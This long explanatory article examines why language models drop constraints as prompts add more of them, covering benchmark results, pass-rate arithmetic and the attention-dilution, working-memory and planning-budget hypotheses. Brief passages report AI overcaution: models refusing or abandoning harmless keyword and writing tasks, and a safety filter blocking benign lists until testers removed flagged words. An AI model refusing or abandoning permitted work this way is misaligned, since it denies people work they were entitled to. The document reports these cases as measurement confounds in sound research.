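# Why language models drop constraints as their number grows: attention, working memory or planning

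## What does it mean for a model to drop a constraint, and what is in dispute?

A constraint is a requirement in a prompt that an answer can either meet or break, such as a length limit or a word to include. Some researchers call it an instruction or a rule. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, often break some constraints when a prompt contains many, even if they reliably meet a single one, and researchers disagree about why.

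Take a request to describe a lighthouse under five constraints. The answer must have exactly three sentences, contain no commas, include the word "harbour", run to no more than thirty words, and end with a question mark. Suppose a model produces this:

The lighthouse stands on a black rock above the harbour. Its lamp turns all night, warning ships away from the reef. Sailors have trusted it for two centuries.

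The answer meets three of the five constraints, since it has three sentences and twenty-eight words and mentions the harbour. The model dropped the other two by putting a comma in the second sentence and ending with a statement.

"Dropped" can describe different kinds of failure. The missing question looks as if the constraint to include one had no effect, but the comma could be a single slip by a model that was otherwise avoiding commas. We can't tell from the answer alone which happened, and much of the dispute is about what happened inside the model before it answered.

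### How a model writes an answer

A model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a long list of numbers and sends the lists through a stack of layers that transform them. The numbers inside the stack are called activations. After the last layer, the model gives each token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The software picks one, adds it to the end of the text, and runs the model again on the longer text. Each run through the layers is a forward pass, and writing the lighthouse description takes more than thirty.

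A model that writes this way cannot revise what it has written, so the comma after "night" stays in the answer. Its earlier choices also limit its later ones. By the end of the second sentence, it has used twenty-one of its thirty words, which leaves nine for a third sentence that should be a question.

Attention is the operation that carries information from one token to another. Each layer contains many attention heads. At every token, each head gives a weight to that token and to each earlier one, then gathers information from them in proportion to those weights. A formula called softmax makes each head's weights sum to one, so a head that gives more weight to one token has to give less to the rest. When the model reaches the end of the third sentence, the request for a question mark has to influence that position. A head may attend directly to the words of the constraint, or to tokens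 in between that have already picked up the information and hold it in their activations.

Many recent models write a reasoning trace, text that works through the problem, before the final answer. In the lighthouse example, a trace might list the five constraints, try a draft, count the words and catch the comma. Only the final answer has to meet the constraints. The trace also gives the model more sequential steps of computation. He, Fan and colleagues (2026) explain in *Ceiling of a Task* that a forward pass has a fixed number of layers, so a longer prompt gives the model more to process in parallel but no more sequential steps. The model gets more of those steps only by writing a token and reading it back.

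### Two ways to count

Suppose a model writes *m* answers, each under *k* constraints. Let *s*ᵢⱼ be 1 if answer *i* meets constraint *j*, and 0 if it does not. Then:

- Per-constraint pass rate = (1/*mk*) Σᵢ Σⱼ *s*ᵢⱼ, the share of individual constraints that the answers meet.
- Joint pass rate = (1/*m*) Σᵢ Πⱼ *s*ᵢⱼ, the share of answers that meet every constraint.

The product in the second formula is 1 only if the answer meets every constraint. The lighthouse answer scores three out of five on the first measure and zero on the second. Harada, Yamazaki and colleagues (2025), in *When Instructions Multiply*, call the two rates instruction-level and prompt-level accuracy.

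The per-constraint pass rate and the joint pass rate can differ widely. If ten answers each break exactly one of five constraints, the per-constraint rate is 80% and the joint rate is zero. If eight answers meet every constraint and the other two break all five, both rates are 80%. A sentence such as "compliance fell by half" is therefore hard to interpret unless the reader knows which rate fell.

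Both rates count a near miss as a failure. Vasileva (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once*, adds a separate partial score, on which an answer of 48 words against a target of 50 earns about 0.96 even though it fails the constraint. Constraints also differ in how much of the text they cover. Kutomanov (2026), in *Instruction Capacity*, points out that "no commas" applies everywhere a comma could go, so one stray comma and twenty count as the same single failure.

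A short program can check a constraint on commas. The alternative is a judge model, a second language model that reads the answer and checks whether it meets each constraint. Researchers who study large numbers of constraints mostly avoid judge models. Vasileva calls the method circular because the judge also has to track many constraints at once, so it may fail in the same cases as the tested model. Harada and colleagues compared a judge with a program on the same answers and found that the judge was more lenient, by a wider margin when there were more instructions. Relying on the judge would therefore have hidden part of the decline they wanted to measure.

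Programs can also misjudge answers. Kutomanov notes that IFEval, a 2023 benchmark that several later ones build on, added a second, looser check after its first one rejected a required phrase because the model had highlighted it. Programs also cannot test qualities such as tone or factual accuracy, so the research covers commas and word counts much more than whether an answer suits its reader.

It must also be possible to meet all the constraints together, or a failure is not evidence about the model. Harada and colleagues mapped the conflicts among their fifteen instructions and combined only compatible ones. Vasileva used a program that rejects impossible combinations before any model receives them.

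### Four explanations

According to the attention-dilution hypothesis, each constraint receives a smaller share of attention as constraints are added, because attention weights have a fixed sum. Eventually some constraints receive too little to affect the wording. *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026) describes instructions as competing with one another. An instruction with few competitors in a ten-line prompt has many in a sixty-line prompt, where blunt demands such as a word limit may take precedence.

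A second set of explanations borrows the idea of working memory from psychology. On this view, a model can use only a limited number of items at once, and it loses the constraints beyond that number even though they are still in the prompt. George Miller estimated the human limit at about seven items, and Nelson Cowan at about four. Vasileva draws the parallel without claiming a shared mechanism. That caution seems right, since a model can consult its whole prompt at every token, whereas a person reciting digits can't look back at them. Any such limit in a model would therefore have to apply to how much of the prompt it can use at once.

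The planning-budget hypothesis is that a model can coordinate only a limited amount of an answer in advance, and that constraints on the answer as a whole fail when together they require more. For example, to end the lighthouse description with a question in the third sentence and within thirty words, a model has to leave room for the question while it is still writing the first sentence. Models can plan at least a little, since Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes one that picked a rhyme before writing the line that led up to it. This does not show that such planning has a fixed limit, which remains unsettled.

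Independent errors can make a model less likely to meet all its constraints as their number grows, even if it remains as good at each one. If a model meets each constraint 90% of the time and the failures are unrelated, it meets five together 59% of the time (0.9⁵) and ten together 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰). In Vasileva's version of this account, the pass rate for each constraint may also fall as constraints are added. Multiplication then explains the gap between the individual and joint pass rates, but something else must explain why the individual rates fall.

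So the explanations can all be true. Dilution might slightly lower the rate at which a model follows each constraint, and multiplying those rates might turn the small losses into a large one.

The attention and working-memory explanations are easy to confuse. Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents*, a guide for developers, compares people's limited working memory to a model's "attention budget", which every new token depletes. This is fine as practical advice to keep prompts short, but as an explanation it merges two hypotheses. Attention dilution depends on how much text the model's attention is spread over, whereas a memory limit depends on how many items the model has to keep in use.

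Kutomanov raises a different objection, which applies to nearly every experiment of this kind. All the constraints govern the same text, so each new one shrinks the set of acceptable answers and makes the task harder. Even a writer with perfect attention and memory would find five constraints more difficult than one. To avoid this problem, Kutomanov has the model replace certain words in meaningless text. The correct outcome of one replacement rule never depends on another, so adding rules only adds load. The drawback is that this task is unlike anything people ordinarily ask a model to write.

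### Three meanings of "budget"

"Budget" is the most confusing term in this literature because it can mean either a property of the model or a number the user types in.

One meaning is the computation a model can do before it produces an answer. In *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) measure something close to this, the longest sequence of operations that a model can carry out without passing through readable text. For an ordinary language model, that is the depth of one forward pass. Their upper bound for Google's Gemma 3 27B is 11,322 + 20 × log₂*T* operations, where *T* is the length of the text in tokens, so doubling the text raises the bound by only 20 operations.

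When a model commits to its output depends on the task. He et al. prove that a reasoning model has committed to its answer by the end of its trace, in the sense that a computation with no serial reasoning of its own could determine the answer from the prompt and the finished trace. They consider answers produced in a single pass. A three-sentence description takes dozens of passes, and each token commits the model a little further. For constraints, the useful quantity is therefore how much the model computes about later tokens before it produces the next one, which *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) treats as the planning horizon.

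The planning-budget hypothesis belongs under this first meaning, though a model's fixed depth does not prove it. Depth limits how many steps a forward pass can run in sequence, but the pass also runs many computations in parallel, and several simple constraints might need only a few steps each.

"Budget" can also mean the number of tokens available for reasoning. An example in Anthropic's developer documentation page *Extended thinking* sets "budget_tokens" to 10,000 for a request with a total limit of 16,000. On newer models, according to Anthropic's *Steering thinking*, developers choose an effort level, which guides how much the model reasons but doesn't guarantee any token count.

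The last meaning is the maximum length of the output. In Anthropic's system, "max_tokens" is a hard cap on reasoning and answer combined. This token allowance is a setting, not a measure of what the model can do, but it can cause failures that look like dropped constraints. If a long trace uses up most of the allowance, the answer may stop mid-sentence, before the closing question. A larger allowance would fix that failure without improving the model's planning.

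### What each explanation predicts

Researchers can distinguish between the explanations by changing one thing about the prompt or settings. The table shows the expected effect of each change on the per-constraint pass rate for the original constraints. The joint pass rate is less useful because any added constraint that sometimes fails will tend to lower it.

| Explanation | (a) Add irrelevant text | (b) Repeat the constraints near the end | (c) Add constraints that need no coordination | (d) Allow more reasoning |
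|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention dilution | Falls | Rises | Falls | Either way |
| Working-memory limit | Little change, unless the text itself takes up memory | Rises, if repetition refreshes lost items | Falls once the total exceeds the limit | Rises, if the trace serves as notes |
| Planning budget | Little change | Little change | Little change | Rises, mostly for constraints that need coordination |
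| Independent errors | No prediction | No prediction | No change | No prediction |
| **Overlap** | Memory and planning | Dilution and memory | Dilution and memory (fall); planning and independent errors (little or no change) | Memory and planning, and sometimes dilution |

The fourth row contains "No prediction" because the independent-errors account takes as given how reliably a model meets each constraint. It doesn't predict how padding or extra reasoning would affect those rates, though either may well change them. It does predict, in every column, that the joint pass rate will equal the product of the individual rates.

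Adding irrelevant text offers the best chance of isolating dilution, provided the experiment varies length separately from the number of constraints. *On the Paradoxical Interference between Instruction-Following and Task Solving* (2026) lengthens the prompt as a control to test whether length alone lowers performance, but it measures success at the underlying task rather than compliance with the constraints. Even a clean null result would not fully rule out dilution, because attention heads need not spread their weight evenly. If they put no weight on the padding, the constraints would keep the share they had before.

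Dilution predicts that repeating the constraints will help only if the two copies together get more attention than the original did, or if the new position near the answer helps. If the total is fixed, each copy gets half. *When More Becomes Less* (2026) uses this kind of equal division as its baseline for repeated text.

For column (c), an experimenter needs to know which constraints require coordination. Including the word "harbour" plainly requires less coordination than hitting a word count. *When Built-in Thinking Helps and Hurts* (2026) classifies IFEval's constraints. It treats word counts as planning, because the model has to track the total length, and verbatim repetition of the prompt as precision. But the classification is based partly on whether reasoning raised or lowered compliance in the Qwen3 models, so using it to test column (d) on those models would be circular.

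Extra reasoning is the hardest change to interpret. A trace gives the model more serial steps and a place to write notes, so a benefit from it would fit both the planning and the memory explanations. It also puts more text between the prompt and the answer. In the uniform-attention baseline in *A Conditional No-Hair Theorem for Transformers* (2026), the prompt's share of attention shrinks as 1/*t* as the text grows to length *t*, so a long trace could make dilution worse. A trace that restates the constraints just before the answer would counteract this. An experiment that only switches reasoning on and off can't separate these effects.

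## How fast does compliance fall, and how much of the fall is arithmetic?

The tests with the heaviest loads use the simplest kind of constraint, a word that the answer must contain. In *How Many Instructions Can LLMs Follow at Once?*, Jaroslawicz, Whiting and colleagues (2025) had 20 models write business reports around lists of required keywords. Their benchmark, IFScale, runs from 10 keywords to 500 in steps of ten, with five random lists at each step. The researchers took the words from companies' annual reports to the US Securities and Exchange Commission, discarded near-synonyms and kept the 500 that a small language model predicted worst. A program then searched each model's report for the exact words on its list.

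The share of keywords included is a per-constraint pass rate. Here it is for six of the models, with the approximate number of included words in brackets:

| Model | 50 keywords | 100 keywords | 250 keywords | 500 keywords |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 99.6% (50) | 98.4% (98) | 84.8% (212) | 68.9% (345) |
| o3, high effort | 99.6% (50) | 98.2% (98) | 97.8% (245) | 62.8% (314) |
| GPT-4.1 | 98.8% (49) | 95.4% (95) | 74.0% (185) | 48.9% (245) |
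| GPT-4o | 82.8% (41) | 49.0% (49) | 22.2% (56) | 15.4% (77) |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 78.0% (39) | 43.4% (43) | 16.6% (42) | 8.5% (43) |
| Llama 4 Scout | 54.4% (27) | 27.2% (27) | 9.3% (23) | 6.7% (34) |

Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest score at 500 keywords. Jaroslawicz and colleagues sort the declines into three shapes. Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3, both reasoning models, included nearly every keyword up to 150 or more and then fell steeply. GPT-4.1 declined at a roughly steady rate. The last three models in the table dropped sharply at the start and then levelled off between 7% and 15%.

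The counts in brackets may explain that last shape. Claude 3.5 Haiku included about 39 words from a list of 50 and about 43 from a list of 500. If the count stays about the same while the list grows, the percentage falls fast and then flattens. Haiku may have been able to use only a fixed number of constraints, or it may just have written reports of a fixed length. It took between 9 and 12 seconds at every list length, which suggests that its reports hardly grew. Claude 3.7 Sonnet took 17 seconds with 10 keywords and 72 seconds with 500, and it included about 264 of the 500.

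Effort may also matter. When given a list of 250 words to include, OpenAI's o4-mini took more than seven minutes and included about 217. When given 500, it took 29 seconds and included only about 172. A limit on how many words the model could handle would not explain why it included fewer from the longer list.

When models failed, they mostly left the keyword out altogether. Jaroslawicz and colleagues also counted near misses, such as "accountable" instead of the required "accountability". At 500 keywords, omissions outnumbered near misses by at least about four to one in every model, and by 35 to one in Llama 4 Scout. With few keywords, the two kinds of error were closer to equally common.

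Much of the difficulty of IFScale comes from having to write prose. If a model refused, just listed the words or wrote a report that a second model judged incoherent, Jaroslawicz and colleagues asked again. Kutomanov points out that the task would be trivial if a list were acceptable. Instead, each keyword has to fit into a report with all the others. At 500 keywords, o3 wrote only about 1,500 tokens, so roughly every third word had to be a keyword.

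Arize's *Models got an order of magnitude better at following instructions* (2026) shows that these scores dated quickly. Arize, a company that sells tools for monitoring AI systems, reran the benchmark in May 2026. Three of the original models gave much the same curves as before, within about ten percentage points at 500 keywords. Newer models included all 500, so Arize enlarged the vocabulary to 10,000 words and tested longer lists. DeepSeek V4 Pro began to drop words at around 750 and missed nearly half by 2,000. Claude Opus 4.7 included about half at 5,000. Gemini 3.1 Pro did well up to 5,000, and GPT-5.5 still included 99% at that length, despite a dip at 4,000. Arize puts the new ceiling at close to 2,000 keywords, compared with 200 to 300 a year earlier, though it varies widely between models.

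At the highest loads, many failures were largely unrelated to losing track of keywords. Gemini sometimes used its whole output allowance on reasoning and wrote little or no report. GPT-5.5 sometimes stopped partway with a note that the request was impractical. Claude's safety filter refused many of the lists until Arize removed words that a moderation tool had flagged. The percentages at 8,000 keywords therefore reflect missing or unfinished reports as well as forgotten keywords. The GPT-5.5 curve is also based on only 92 calls.

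### Passing every test at once

A score of 99% on 5,000 keywords still leaves about 50 words out of the report. On the joint pass rate, that report fails.

If failures are independent and a model meets each constraint with probability *p*, it meets all *k* constraints with probability *p*ᵏ. At 95% per constraint, it meets all of ten constraints 60% of the time and all of eighty 1.7% of the time. The joint rate falls to one half when *k* reaches ln 0.5 / ln *p*. For a reliable model, this is roughly 0.69 divided by the failure rate per constraint, so halving the failure rate roughly doubles it. The joint rate reaches one half between 13 and 14 constraints at 95% per constraint, and at 69 constraints at 99%.

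Failures on different constraints may also be related. If a model meets each of ten constraints in 95% of its answers, the share of answers that meet all ten can be anywhere from 50% to 95%. It is 50% if no answer breaks more than one constraint, and 95% if the same 5% of answers break all ten.

To find out whether a model also becomes less reliable at each constraint, an experiment has to report both rates for the same answers, as Harada and colleagues did. Their ManyIFEval benchmark takes 216 writing tasks and attaches between one and ten instructions to each, so that the task stays the same while the load grows. These are the results for GPT-4o, next to two predictions that assume unrelated failures:

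| Instructions | Pass rate per instruction | Joint rate predicted from 0.94 throughout | Joint rate predicted from the second column | Joint rate observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| 5 | 0.89 | 0.73 | 0.56 | 0.57 |
| 10 | 0.85 | 0.54 | 0.20 | 0.21 |

If GPT-4o had followed each of ten instructions as reliably as it followed one, it would have followed all ten in 54% of its answers, but it did so in only 21%. Compliance also fell more than multiplication predicts between five and ten instructions. GPT-4o followed all five in 57.4% of its answers, which predicts 33% (0.574²) at ten if nothing else changes, but the observed rate was 21.3%. The small drop in the per-instruction rate, from 89% to 85%, is enough to account for the difference.

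The fall in the table from 94% to 21% has no fixed arithmetic share, because arithmetic and load magnify each other and the split depends on which is applied first. If arithmetic comes first, it accounts for 40 points (94% to 54%) and load for 33 (54% to 21%). If load comes first, lowering the rate for a single instruction from 0.94 to 0.85 accounts for only nine points, and multiplication accounts for the rest.

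Some of the drop may come from a harder mix of instructions rather than from their number. GPT-4o's pass rates on the fifteen types of instruction, each tested alone, average about 0.90. It scored 0.94 on prompts with one instruction, so those prompts probably contained more than their share of easy types. A prompt with ten instructions has to use most of the fifteen types, including hard ones.

Harada and colleagues made a comparison that deals with this problem, using six models. They predicted the joint rate by multiplying the pass rates of the particular instructions in each prompt. With rates measured on each instruction alone, the predictions for ten instructions missed by 0.34 on average. With rates measured among nine other instructions, they missed by 0.02. So the multiplication works, but only with pass rates that load has already lowered. (The joint rate also falls smoothly. A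 regression that used nothing but the number of instructions, fitted on prompts with up to nine, predicted the result at ten to within 0.03.)

Stronger models' compliance with each instruction fell less. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's rate per instruction fell only from 0.95 to 0.93, but its joint rate still halved, to 0.48. The reasoning model o3-mini, at its highest effort setting, kept a rate of 0.98 per instruction and met all ten instructions in 78% of answers. Google's small Gemma 2 2B fell from 0.80 to 0.55 per instruction and never met all ten.

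### When the average rate misleads

Harada and colleagues ran a second benchmark, in which models solve short Python problems under up to six style rules. GPT-4o's pass rate per rule stayed between 0.92 and 0.94 however many rules applied, while its rate of passing every rule at once fell from 0.93 with one rule to 0.68 with six. If the model passed each of six rules independently at a rate of 0.94, it would pass all six at a rate of 0.94⁶, or 0.69, so the fall is almost entirely arithmetic and no load effect is needed to explain it.

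Claude 3.5 Sonnet behaved quite differently on the same problems. With six rules it averaged 0.80 per rule, which would suggest a joint rate of 0.26, but the observed rate was 0.01. A limit of 79 characters per line caused the gap. Claude met this limit 97% of the time when it was the only rule and 2% of the time alongside the other five. An answer that breaks the limit fails even if it meets the other five rules. Whenever pass rates differ between rules, their product is lower than it would be if every rule had the average rate.

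It is harder to say why compliance with the line limit collapsed. Two of the other rules require a licence notice and a written description of every function, and both add long lines of prose to the code, which may have made the limit harder to keep. Claude may instead have lost track of the limit. Kutomanov cites this as a case where the data cannot distinguish a limitation of the model from the greater difficulty of following the rules together.

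Adding constraints can also make models worse at the task itself, which a compliance score alone doesn't measure. In the Python benchmark, the share of programs that ran correctly stayed fairly steady as style rules accumulated, but performance in mathematics seems more fragile. *On the Paradoxical Interference between Instruction-Following and Task Solving* describes a test in which eight models tried to solve math problems while including between 1 and 16 required keywords. The share of problems they solved dropped sharply with the first few keywords.

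### Zero perfect answers at eighty rules

The joint rate also falls in newer models. In *Prompt Design at Scale*, Eliav (2026) tested five models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, on short essays under 10 to 160 rules. Five rules were always present: a word-count range, a set number of paragraphs, a fixed first word, a fixed closing sentence and a ban on exclamation marks. Each of the others required or forbade a word. Eliav collected 160 essays from each model at each number of rules, varying the rules' format and position in the prompt.

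Sonnet 5 followed every rule in 94% of essays with 10 rules, 75% with 20, 24% with 40 and 0% with 80. Gemini 3.5 Flash did best of the five models with 80 rules, following all of them in three of 160 essays. With 120 rules, none of the five models produced an essay that followed every rule.

A model can score zero and still follow most of its rules. A model that followed each of 80 rules 95% of the time, with unrelated failures, would produce only about three perfect essays in 160. When the share of perfect essays is this low, we can't use it to distinguish a model that breaks four rules per essay from one that breaks forty.

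The decline toward zero is more informative. If Sonnet 5 had kept the reliability it showed at 10 rules, its joint rate would have been 77% at 40 rules and 60% at 80. The true gap between expected and observed rates is probably wider, because half of the first ten rules are the harder fixed ones, while each later rule only requires a single word. Eliav also reports that the joint rate still collapses by 80 rules when only the five fixed rules are counted. Multiplication cannot explain that drop, because the number of rules counted stays the same. Either the added rules made the model less reliable, or the task got harder because the model had to fit more required words into an essay of limited length.

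### The Constraint Saturation Evaluation

Vasileva set out to measure the whole curve with a wider variety of constraints. The Constraint Saturation Evaluation has 36 types of constraint in eight groups. Some simply forbid a word, while others require an exact number of words, sentences whose first words run in alphabetical order, or correct equations embedded in the text. Fifteen models wrote on assigned topics under 1 to 12 constraints at a time. This gave 314,108 checks on prompts that a model could in principle satisfy.

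Vasileva's design guards against a problem in ManyIFEval, where the effect of having more constraints is mixed with the effect of having harder ones. Vasileva kept each constraint's settings in the same range however many constraints a prompt had. A target word count, for example, was always between 40 and 60. The order of the constraints was random. Judged by how often models met each constraint alone, the constraints in prompts with many were no harder than those in prompts with few. The control is imperfect because about 98% of random combinations of twelve constraints are impossible to satisfy, and the combinations that remain are unusual.

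Averaged over the models, the per-constraint pass rate follows a simple rule:

rate(*k*) = 72.0% × 0.922ᵏ⁻¹

With each added constraint, the average rate fell to 92.2% of its previous level. It was 72% with one constraint, about 41% with eight and about 29% with twelve. Vasileva fitted this rule to prompts with up to eight constraints, and it predicted the results for nine to twelve with an average error of 0.2 percentage points. The joint rate fell much faster, from 71% with one constraint to 5.7% with eight and 1.4% with twelve.

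Multiplication alone doesn't explain all of the collapse, which Vasileva calls "pure multiplicative accumulation", because it would leave the per-constraint rate at 72%. Something in the model or the task must cause the factor of 0.922.

GPT-5.5, the strongest model, shows most clearly how much this matters. It met a single constraint 98.4% of the time. If that rate had held and failures were independent, its chance of meeting every constraint would have fallen to one half at about 43 constraints. It fell below one half at seven, by which point its rate per constraint had dropped to 83.8%. For a very reliable model, multiplication alone lowers the joint rate only slightly over so few constraints, and most of the fall comes from the drop in the rate per constraint.

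The same model, GPT-5.5, included 99% of 5,000 keywords in Arize's test. The two results are compatible because Arize counted individual words while Vasileva counted perfect answers, and because compliance falls less for required words than for most other constraints as more are added. The number of instructions a model can follow therefore depends on which instructions they are and whether it has to follow all of them.

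### Why 0.407⁸ gives the wrong answer

With eight constraints, answers met each one 40.7% of the time on average. Raising that average to the eighth power (0.407⁸) gives less than 0.1%. But 5.7% of answers met all eight, more than fifty times that share.

The main mistake is to average the models' rates before multiplying. If one model meets every constraint and another meets none, raising their average rate of 50% to the eighth power predicts that 0.4% of answers will meet all eight constraints, but half of them do. The fifteen models differed somewhat less than this, but at eight constraints their rates still ranged from 12% for DeepSeek V4 Pro to 80% for GPT-5.5. Raising each model's rate to the eighth power and then averaging gives 1.5%, about three quarters of which comes from GPT-5.5.

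That still falls short of 5.7%. One reason is that some sets of eight constraints are mostly easy, and models meet all eight far more often in those sets than in an average one. Another is that some failures make most of the constraints fail at once. Gemini 3.1 Pro met 42.1% of constraints across all loads and produced a perfect answer 39.4% of the time, so it nearly always passed everything or failed most things. Vasileva traces this to formatting. The prompts asked models to put their answer between tags, but Gemini did so less than half the time, and when the tags were missing, the program graded its reasoning along with its answer. Refusals have a similar effect, and GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 Pro refused about half of the solvable prompts that they failed.

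Even within one model, raising the per-constraint rate to the power of the number of constraints can give the wrong joint rate. GPT-5.5 met 85.8% of constraints in prompts with six, so it would meet all six in 40% of prompts if failures were independent. It did so in at least 50%, which means its failures were somewhat concentrated in the same prompts, whether because of hard prompts, refusals or something else.

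The smooth rule that reliability falls by 7.8% with each constraint is also a product of averaging, in this case across fifteen quite different curves. Claude 4.7 Opus and DeepSeek V4 Pro, for example, don't follow it. Claude met 79% of constraints when it had one and 85% when it had three, and it did not fall below its starting point until six. DeepSeek fell from 81% with one constraint to 18% with five, partly because of a limit on output length, since its decline slowed when Vasileva allowed longer outputs.

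Averaging also explains why models seem to do better than expected at low loads. Vasileva found that models given only one constraint beat a prediction that assumes constraints fail independently by 26 percentage points. A single constraint has no others to depend on, so the prediction itself must be wrong. It appears to use each constraint's average pass rate across all loads, which is far lower than its pass rate alone. Vasileva also attributes the gap to the baseline rather than to extra care by the models.

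### What unrelated failures leave open

To find out whether constraints interfere with one another, Vasileva measured how often pairs of them failed in the same answer. The measure is the phi coefficient, the ordinary correlation applied to two pass-or-fail results:

φ = (*P*₁₂ − *p*₁*p*₂) / √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) *p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the pass rates of the two constraints, and *P*₁₂ is the rate at which both pass. A φ of 1 means that they always pass or fail together, and 0 means that the two results are independent. Vasileva computed φ separately for each model and compared only answers under the same number of constraints. The mean φ over 601 pairs was 0.067. For two constraints that each pass half the time, this correlation raises the rate at which both pass from 25% to 26.7%.

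The pairs that did fail together usually depended on the same feature of the text. For example, one constraint fixes the number of sentences, and another requires their first letters to spell a word, which also fixes their number. A model that writes one sentence too few breaks both, and φ for that pair was 0.50.

Even a small correlation between pairs matters when there are eight constraints. Suppose some answers are better than others by just enough to produce φ = 0.067 between every pair. Eight constraints that each pass 40.7% of the time would then all pass in about 0.5% of answers, roughly six times the rate if failures were independent. Vasileva took the median across models for each pair, so the mean of 0.067 also doesn't show the models whose answers passed or failed as a whole.

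Failures are not always weakly correlated, either. An earlier version of the study also tested ten models that read images, which had to select items from generated scenes under up to eight constraints. Vasileva found a correlation of 0.89 between failures in that test. A model that misread the scene got nearly everything wrong, while one that read it accurately did almost as well when constraints were added.

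Vasileva takes the low correlation in text as evidence that constraints accumulate and do not interfere. It is evidence against interference between particular pairs, but very weak evidence against a limit that all the constraints share. Suppose a model divides a fixed amount of attention equally among its constraints, so that each of eight gets an eighth. Each would be less reliable than it would be alone. If each then failed independently, the correlation between failures at eight constraints would be zero, even though the shared limit had caused the whole decline. Vasileva rightly compares answers only at the same load, but this removes the variation in load that would reveal such a limit.

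The correlations are more useful for testing a simpler limit, a fixed number of slots for constraints. Suppose a model can hold exactly four constraints, picks four of the eight at random, meets those and breaks the rest. Each constraint it picks leaves fewer slots for the others, so failures would be negatively correlated, at −1/7 or about −0.14, and no answer would meet all eight. Only one of the 601 pairs had a correlation below −0.05, so a fixed number of slots looks unlikely. However, if the number of slots varied from answer to answer, that would raise the correlations and could hide the pattern.

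Kutomanov also objects that adding constraints to a shared text makes the task itself harder. The best evidence that this doesn't fully explain the decline comes from Kutomanov's own word-replacement task, which avoids the problem. On that task, GPT-4o mini made 95% of the replacements correctly with about 37 or 38 rules, or half as many rules when every word in the text needed replacing, and did worse with more. On IFScale, the same model included 94% of the keywords from a list of 10 and 66% from a list of 50. The need to write coherent prose may explain the faster decline on IFScale, but the two tasks differ in too many other ways to estimate how much difficulty it adds.

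## Does each constraint get too little attention as constraints multiply?

Models follow each constraint less reliably as the number of constraints grows. Multiplying fixed success rates for the individual constraints cannot explain this decline, but attention dilution might. A simple version of dilution follows from the softmax formula.

### The dilution argument

At each token, an attention head gives a score to every token it can draw on. Softmax raises *e* to the power of each score and divides by the total, so token *i* gets the weight

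*w*ᵢ = exp(*s*ᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(*s*ⱼ)

Suppose a head can draw on *n* tokens, one of which states a constraint. That token scores Δ higher than the others, which all have the same score. The common score cancels, leaving the constraint with a weight of

*w* = exp(Δ) / (exp(Δ) + *n* − 1)

With a lead of Δ = 5, the constraint counts for as much as 148 ordinary tokens, because exp(5) is about 148. It therefore gets more than half of the attention in a text of 100 tokens, but only about 1.5% in a text of 10,000.

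| Tokens in the text | Weight on the constraint if Δ = 5 | Δ needed to keep a weight of 0.60 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.60 | 5.0 |
| 1,000 | 0.13 | 7.3 |
| 10,000 | 0.015 | 9.6 |

The last column comes from solving the formula for the lead:

Δ = ln(*n* − 1) + ln(*w* / (1 − *w*))

The second term depends only on the weight we want to keep, so the lead has to grow with ln *n*. Each time the text gets ten times longer, Δ must rise by about 2.3. The derivation doesn't show whether real heads do this. A model computes its scores afresh for every text, and it could learn during training to give constraints a bigger lead in longer ones.

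### More text or more constraints?

The formula so far covers dilution by length, in which a single constraint competes with ordinary text. Competition between constraints works differently. Take *k* constraints of one token each, all with the same lead over 1,000 ordinary tokens. Each constraint then gets

exp(Δ) / (*k* exp(Δ) + 1,000)

With Δ = 5, a lone constraint gets 13% of the head's attention. Ten constraints get 6% each, and a hundred get 0.9% each, or 94% together. Because total attention to the constraints rises while each one's share falls, measuring only the total could miss the competition between them.

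A larger lead over ordinary text helps a constraint keep attention in a long context, but it doesn't reduce competition among constraints. If Δ rises to 10, a lone constraint gets 96% of the head's attention, but a hundred constraints with that same lead can get at most 1% each. To give one constraint more than that, the head would have to score it above the other ninety-nine.

Prompts usually vary in both ways at once, and their instructions may also conflict. In *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning*, Jo asked Claude Sonnet 4.6 whether to walk or drive to a car wash 100 metres away. The correct answer is to drive, since the car has to be there. With a ten-line prompt to work through the situation, task, action and result, the model answered correctly in all 20 trials and then in 100 more. Jo then put the same four steps into a prompt of more than 60 lines from an interview-coaching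 product. The model got 0 of 20 right with one user profile and 6 of 20 with another.

Jo calls this "instruction dilution", but the answers suggest a conflict between two instructions. The long prompt also told the model to "lead with specifics", which pushed it to state a conclusion first. One answer began "Short answer: Walk." and then went through the four steps, correctly noting that the car had to be at the car wash. The model still followed the instruction to reason, but only after it had given its answer. The same two instructions might well conflict in a short prompt.

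*On the Paradoxical Interference between Instruction-Following and Task Solving*, by Qi, Peng and colleagues, makes a better attempt to separate the effect of length from that of constraints. They took maths problems that a model had already solved and wrote five constraints based on features of its successful answer, such as length or method. The model could therefore satisfy the constraints and still solve the problem. As a control, they reworded the original problem to make it as long as the version with constraints.

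Six models still solved 87% to 91% of the problems when constraints were added, compared with 93% to 98% when the problems were only reworded at greater length. Qi and colleagues call the effect of length negligible. That seems too strong, because five of the six models lost at least about half as many problems to rewording alone as to the constraints. Some of this loss may have another cause, since each model was tested only on problems it had already solved and its results could only get worse. Still, adding constraints caused more failures than longer wording alone.

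### Why a small share might be enough

The simple formula describes one attention head, but a model has many. If ten heads each put most of their weight on a different constraint, the ten constraints don't have to share one head's attention.

A small attention weight can also have a large effect. To produce its output, a head multiplies each token's weight by a list of numbers computed from that token, then adds up the results. If the numbers for a constraint are large, or if later layers amplify them, a weight of 2% could be enough.

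The model also doesn't need every constraint at every token. A request for a postscript matters most at the point where the postscript could begin. *Counterfactual Constraint-Conditioned On-Policy Distillation for Multi-Constraint Instruction Following* (2026) measures each constraint's effect by comparing the model's predictions with and without it. In a 330-token answer that had to end with a postscript, the effect of that constraint peaked at tokens 257 and 258, which spell "Postscript". This is only one answer, and a ban on commas would matter at far more tokens. But when constraints matter at different tokens, adding more doesn't necessarily make them all compete for attention at once.

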